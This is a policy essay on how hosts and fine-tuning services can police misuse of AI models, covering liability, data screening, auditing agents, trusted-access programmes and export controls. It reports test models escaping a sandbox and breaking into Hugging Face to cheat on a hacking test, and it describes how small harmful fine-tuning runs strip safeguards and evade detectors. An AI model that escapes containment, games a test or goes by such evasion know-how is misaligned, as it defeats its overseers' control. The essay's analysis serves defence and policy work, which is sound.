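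The resold accounts weaken the case that closed models are much safer than open-weight ones. A buyer of resold access gets past the identity check because somebody else has already passed it, much as a smurfing group used its members' valid identification to buy cold tablets. A host therefore has to monitor how people use their accounts as well as check customers at sign-up. It can do so with a closed model, but not with a copy running on an attacker's own machine.

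In July 2026, closed models that OpenAI was testing with their safeguards off escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a hacking test. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) expects open models to be capable of something similar before long. He cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on the measure. Adding that lag to the date of the attack suggests that open models could reach this level between November 2026 and February 2027. This estimate is rough, because the models OpenAI was testing included an unreleased one that was better than anything it sold.

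Hugging Face's response to the attack shows how restricting open models could hurt victims of cyberattacks. The company asked leading closed models to help analyse the intrusion, but this required sending them real attack commands, and their safeguards could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. It instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open model, on its own machines. The model helped it work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days, and the company did not have to send the stolen passwords or attack code to anyone else.

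### Should a host be liable?

A host that was liable for its customers' crimes would have a strong reason to look for them. It can detect them more easily than a repository or a chip supplier can, because it sees the requests. The case for liability is strongest where a host has ignored clear warnings, such as repeated reports that an account is running a fraud.

Making hosts liable for every harm, however careful they had been, would work badly. Suppose a large host earns $200,000 a year from running an open model, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a customer's crime leads to a $500 million court award against it. The expected cost is $500,000 a year, so the host drops the model. A tiny competitor with $1 million in assets can lose no more than that, so at the same odds its expected cost is only $1,000 a year and it keeps running the model. The rule would move customers from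 a host that can afford a security team to one that can't. Compulsory insurance would correct this, but it would be expensive for honest small hosts.

Hosts that stayed in business would probably refuse more requests. Moonshot compared several models on its own set of 80 programming tasks, some of them related to security. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused one task and passed 13 to a fallback, while safeguards in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol blocked ten. Programmers who now use open models to avoid such refusals would face them on hosted open models too. A large company or a well-funded criminal could buy a server and run the model without a filter. A small security firm that depends on a host would have to accept the filter, even if it needed the model to investigate an attack on a client.

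A narrower duty would avoid much of this. A host would be liable only if it failed to take specified steps, such as identifying customers who buy large amounts of computing power, filtering requests about biological weapons and acting on credible reports of abuse. Security firms could prove their identity once and then use the model with fewer restrictions. The duty would need to cover small hosts too, because dangerous customers would know to use any that were exempt. Free filters and a shared list of banned customers would help keep small hosts' costs down.

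## Fine-tuning services: what a provider can check

A company that fine-tunes models for customers can learn more about those customers than a host can, because each one has to hand over its training examples. The company also runs the training, so it can stop a job before the customer gets a finished model.

### From the account to the finished model

The customer first opens an account. Microsoft requires a subscription to Azure, its cloud service. The American company Thinking Machines requires accurate account details under the *Service Terms of Use* for its fine-tuning service, Tinker. Customers also have to confirm that they are not on a sanctions list or based in a country under a full embargo. They could lie about this, so a provider that wants more certainty has to ask for documents.

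The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* describes a policy, in force since 8 July 2026, under which some Claude users must submit a government ID and a selfie. An outside firm, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic consults them only when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. Checking identity makes it harder for a banned customer to return under another name, but it reveals little about what a new customer intends.

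The customer then uploads training data, which the provider can screen. Microsoft uses automated software for this. If the software finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer pays nothing. The customer also receives a message naming the categories of harmful content found, such as violence or self-harm.

During training, the provider can save copies of the model and test them with prompts. Tinker already offers both functions to customers who want to check their progress, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025). A provider could use them to detect when a model stops refusing harmful requests. It could also mix examples of safe behaviour into the customer's data, so that training on the new task also reinforces refusals.

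Microsoft tests a fine-tuned model for harmful answers before the customer can use it. If the model stays on the provider's computers, the provider can also monitor what people ask it and suspend a customer who misuses it.

### Who keeps the weights

A provider has more of these controls if it keeps the weights. OpenAI's customers can fine-tune some of its closed models but never receive the weights. Tinker's customers fine-tune open models and can download the tuned weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can also download an open model and fine-tune it without a provider.

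| Control | Closed model, kept by its developer | Open model tuned on Tinker | Open model tuned on one's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Yes | Yes | No |
| Screening the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Testing the finished model | Yes | Yes, before the download | No |
| Monitoring later use | Yes | Only while the model stays on Tinker | No |
| Suspension | Cuts off the model | Cuts off the service but not downloaded copies | No |

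Thinking Machines opened its fine-tuning service, Tinker, to all customers in December 2025. Tinker uses a method called LoRA, which trains a small set of additional parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. A customer can download the additional parameters with a single command (Thinking Machines, *Downloading Weights*), combine them with the original model, which is already public, and run the result anywhere.

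Under its terms, Thinking Machines may monitor customers' use of Tinker but doesn't have to. It can immediately suspend a customer for breaking its rules or creating a security risk. Most customers who leave get 30 days to export their files, but the company doesn't have to give that time to a customer it removes for a breach. These powers are useful only if someone notices the problem before the customer downloads the model.

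Thinking Machines also has a *Model Acceptable Use Policy* for its own open models, called Inkling. The policy forbids removing the models' safeguards for prohibited purposes but, like any licence for open weights, is hard to enforce against someone with a private copy.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* argues that hosted fine-tuning is a useful stage between letting people send requests to a model and publishing its weights. Customers can adapt the model, while the provider can still monitor them and revoke access. The paper acknowledges that this allows more serious misuse than requests alone. The argument is sound if the weights stay with the provider, but for an open model on Tinker it holds only until the customer downloads the weights.

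Tinker mainly adds convenience, and little beyond what a skilled person with enough hardware could already do to the same open model. Spreading a training run across many graphics cards normally takes specialised skills, but Tinker does it automatically for a customer who writes a simple program. A malicious customer whom Tinker refuses can still tune the same model elsewhere. Refusal is more effective when the developer of a closed model does it, because the customer can't tune that model anywhere else, although they may settle for a weaker open one.

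### How often auditors catch harmful jobs

People have repeatedly got harmful training jobs past providers' screening. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested whether an AI agent could do better by investigating each job as a human auditor might. Schulman works for Thinking Machines, which has a direct interest in the answer.

The agent was a version of Claude with access to the training data and to the model before and after training. It could read examples from the data, query both versions of the model, and run a standard test of 330 harmful requests, which it could adapt to what it found in the data. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

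The researchers used eight harmful models, all of which had passed OpenAI's existing checks, and five harmless ones. They audited each model 20 times with each set of tools. The detection rates below are for a cut-off that wrongly flags 1% of the audits of harmless models:

| What the agent could use | Harmful audits detected |
|---|---|
| Questions to the two models | 1.4% |
| The standard test | 19.4% |
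| The training data | 23.1% |
| Data, questions and an adapted test | 47.7% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

Testing a finished model without looking at its training data misses most of the harm, because the tester does not know what to look for. Fine-tuning services can therefore detect harm more easily than ordinary hosts, which receive a model that somebody else has already altered and may never see the data. Using more tools did not always help, and one large combination had a detection rate of only 4.2%.

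The 56.2% figure also depends heavily on a single audit. Each set of tools was used in 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm. With a cut-off strict enough to avoid it, the detection rate with all tools falls to 6.2%.

Repeating the audit gives steadier results. The researchers had an eleventh agent review ten audits of the same job, using only the data and questions to the models. This detected harmful jobs in 49.4% of cases with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. It also takes more than ten times the work of a single audit.
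Finding no false alarms in 100 audits doesn't rule out a false-alarm rate of a few percent, since a detector that wrongly flags 3% of harmless jobs would produce that result about one time in twenty. Egler and colleagues conclude that attackers could still often evade their agent and that it needs more work before providers rely on it.

Other researchers look inside the model instead of at its answers. *CANARY* (2026) describes a detector that searches a model's internal states for traces of harmful training, which can appear before the model's answers show anything wrong. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) looks for planted biases that appear only when a user asks for a certain kind of task. In one test it identified the right task in 15 of 16 successfully altered models and wrongly flagged none of 18 clean ones. But a detector that wrongly flags 15% of clean models would still flag none of 18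 about one time in twenty.

The check with the highest known detection rate is monitoring a model in use. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity as it processes each request. They detected one class of attack with over 99% accuracy and recognised variants that were not in their training data, with low to moderate false-alarm rates. This method takes little computing power, but a provider can use it only while the model stays on its own machines, not after a customer downloads it.

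### Harmless data can weaken safeguards too

A provider that looks only for malicious customers will miss those who weaken a model's safeguards by accident. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports tests on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat. Training on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, made both models answer most harmful requests. Training on popular, harmless datasets also made them answer more harmful requests, though the effect was smaller.

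This happens because ordinary fine-tuning rewards a model for doing the customer's task well, but not for continuing to refuse requests it refused before. Screening the data cannot prevent this, because the data contains nothing objectionable.

Whether a result counts as a "false alarm" also depends on what the provider is checking for. Egler and colleagues found that their agent had good reasons for giving some harmless jobs high scores. One model, tuned on Kashmiri text, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very coherent or useful. Its high score was wrong if the agent was meant to find malicious customers, but partly right if the agent was meant to find weakened models.

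### Ten malicious jobs in 100,000

Suppose a service runs 100,000 fine-tuning jobs and 10 of them are malicious. The scale is realistic, since OpenAI reported early on that customers of its service had trained hundreds of thousands of models. Suppose also that a detector catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,990, or about 1,000. Of the roughly 1,009 jobs it flags, 9 are malicious, fewer than 1 in 100.

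The detector in this example is much better than the agent that Egler and colleagues tested. With that agent's 56.2% detection rate, about 1 in 180 flagged jobs would be malicious. But in their experiment, 90 of the 91 flagged audits were of harmful models, because most of the models they audited were harmful.

Human review of the flags is affordable. If each takes an hour and costs $60, the total is about $60,500, or some $6,700 for each malicious job found and 61 cents for each job the service runs. A provider could add 61 cents to the price of each job without losing many customers. The cost would be hard to justify for catching small-time spammers, but well worth paying if one of the nine malicious jobs could have led to a serious attack.

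A second automatic check could reduce the work. If it performed as well as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would leave about 8 malicious jobs and 10 harmless ones. But two detectors will often misclassify the same unusual data, so the second check would remove fewer false alarms than this estimate suggests.

For the same reason, the false alarms will fall unevenly on customers. A firm that works in a rare language, teaches programmers about security flaws or studies proteins may trigger the detector every time, while a firm that writes product descriptions never does. A false-alarm rate of 1% overall could mean that a few legitimate businesses can hardly use the service.

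When a model wrongly fails a provider's safety tests, the customer might spend weeks looking for a fault in harmless data. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer described training a model to turn questions about data into a plan of steps. The finished model failed OpenAI's safety tests. The customer then repeated an earlier job that had passed, with the same data and settings, and it failed too. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent the problem and that new jobs should work.

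The harm from a false alarm depends on how the provider responds. Closing every flagged account would punish more than 100 innocent customers for each guilty one. A provider could instead finish the fine-tuning job and keep the model on its own computers until somebody has reviewed it. Most customers could then start work at once, much as a hospital patient can start an antibiotic before the laboratory results arrive. Anthropic uses a similar approach for ordinary requests. When safeguards on its Fable 5 model block a request, an older model answers it.

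### Applying stewardship to fine-tuning

Antibiotic stewardship starts with knowing what a treatment is for, and a fine-tuning service could likewise ask each customer to state a purpose on a form. Customers can lie, but the service can compare their answers with the data they upload. A customer who claims to be building a booking assistant but uploads material on viruses should have to explain the mismatch. A vaccine laboratory that uploads the same material after describing its work should face fewer questions than it would without the form.

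Providers already grade permissions to some extent. Thinking Machines lets Tinker customers download certain tuned open models. On its free research tier, customers can send requests to the company's own closed models but may not tune or download them. A fuller scheme could let any customer download a small model but keep more capable ones on the provider's servers. It could also reserve the most sensitive kinds of tuning for customers with a known employer and a good record.

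A provider has to keep records to review how a tuned model is later used. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days to study attempts to bypass the safeguards, and acknowledges in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that this harms its relations with customers. A hospital that tunes a model on patients' letters may not accept this condition. The reviewer also has to be independent of the model under review. A provider could use the tuned model itself to judge whether a request looks harmful, but the customer may have trained it to label harmful requests as harmless.

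Feedback works much better on careless customers than on malicious ones. If a provider tells a company building a product for schools that its model answered 2% of harmful test requests before training and 15% afterwards, the company can add examples of refusals and train again. A malicious customer could use the same information to prepare a better attempt. Microsoft's approach of naming the category of harm seems a reasonable compromise, since it helps an honest customer find the problem without identifying the exact examples.

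The base rate is also much more favorable for detecting accidental damage. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 jobs accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, and a test finds 80% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags about 4,950 jobs, of which 4,000 did weaken the safeguards. About four in five flags for careless damage are then correct, even if the test's flags for malice are almost always wrong, so a provider can act on the result without accusing anybody.

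Sharing reports about suspicious customers is riskier. It would stop a banned customer from moving to the next provider. European sellers of explosives ingredients already have to report suspicious purchases to the authorities. But if services shared every flag in the example, about 1,000 innocent customers could be shut out everywhere. Services would do better to share only cases that a person has confirmed, and to let customers see and contest the report.

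Confidentiality is another obstacle to a shared list. Tinker's terms treat customers' datasets as confidential and provide for sharing usage data with outsiders only in anonymous or combined form, so a list would probably require new terms or a change in the law. Providers can more easily share information about methods of misuse, because it need not identify anyone. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises to tell the US government when it finds significant patterns of misuse. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of methods for bypassing safeguards.

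### Trusted-access programmes

Some developers already give vetted organisations more access than the public gets. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is open to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners in a programme called Project Glasswing could use it, to defend computer systems. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI likewise gave GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first. OpenAI's users also seem to have different levels of access to its hacking models, since it advises users of one that it is retiring to move to "the most capable cyber model available to you".

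Defenders have had encouraging results with such access so far. Thinking Machines notes that Claude Mythos Preview, which Glasswing partners received before the public, found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. It also cites a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which the winning team had fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. The contest is the better argument for vetted fine-tuning, because the team needed to change the model as well as use it.

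Neither result shows that vetting works, because the number of flaws found measures the ability of the model and its users. To judge the vetting, we would also need to know how many trusted users misused or leaked their access, and how many competent defenders applied but didn't get access. A small security firm without famous customers may need the model as much as a large bank does, but have a harder time proving that it can be trusted.

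### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals from using the two models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everybody.

The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. It also reports Anthropic's reply that the method revealed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. In Anthropic's later tests, many weaker models found the same flaws, and every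 model tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If these results are right, the marginal risk was small, but Anthropic ran the tests in its own defence.

Rozenshtein thinks the order had a plausible legal basis but doubts that the law supported its full scope. Export law has not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, and in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend it to some remote access. The order was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

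The government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of vetted American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on the public model on 30 June. A short list of known organisations is much easier to check than hundreds of millions of users. Fine-tuning services probably have thousands of customers, so checking them is closer to checking the short list. But a company's account does not show which employee is using it or that person's nationality.

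Nationality is also a poor guide to who is dangerous. The order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while shutting out Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom may have been working on the safeguards. The company ended the dispute by adding a stricter filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests than before.

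### OpenAI's withdrawal from self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing the service through which customers tune its models themselves. It is doing so in stages:

| Date | Who can no longer start a fine-tuning job |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never used the service |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | All remaining customers |

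In an email quoted by Sawers (2026) in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, OpenAI told developers that it was withdrawing the service because its newer models follow instructions much better, writing good prompts is now cheaper and faster than fine-tuning, and fewer customers need fine-tuning. The quoted text does not mention misuse, so the withdrawal is not evidence that OpenAI had found fine-tuning impossible to police.

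Tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide lists only three models that customers can still tune, all from the GPT-4.1 family, and OpenAI will retire two of them on 14 January 2027. A customer who tunes either one in the first days of January will be able to use the result for little more than a week.

The withdrawal could still affect safety by moving customers elsewhere. Google and Anthropic continue to offer managed fine-tuning of closed models through cloud services. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic's usage policy and regional limits apply to customers who reach its models through Amazon. Customers who move to these services remain under similar controls, while those who switch to an open model on Tinker or on their own machines will face fewer. Many others will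 write better prompts instead of fine-tuning, which removes the risk that their training weakens a model's safeguards. Nobody yet knows how many will take each route.

### When EU law treats a modifier as the provider

European law can place duties on the customer as well. Under the AI Act, a company that has a general-purpose model developed and puts it on the market under its own name is the model's provider, even if the training ran on somebody else's machines. According to guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a person who modifies an existing model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

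A modifier who cannot find out how much compute was used to train the original model uses a third of the Act's threshold instead. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The new provider's duties are mostly limited to the modification, so it has to document the additional training and the data it used, but not the whole original model. Someone who modifies a systemic-risk model this heavily also has to assess and reduce systemic risks.

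Hardly any customer of a fine-tuning service will reach these thresholds. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is

6 × parameters in use × word fragments in the data.

For a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time and a dataset of 10 million fragments, this gives 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. A third of 10²⁵ is more than 500,000 times as much.

The threshold is a sensible way to decide who must document a heavily retrained model, but it would be a very poor way to find dangerous modifications, because the computing power a job uses has little to do with the harm it can cause. Training on the ten examples that undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards cost less than 20 cents.
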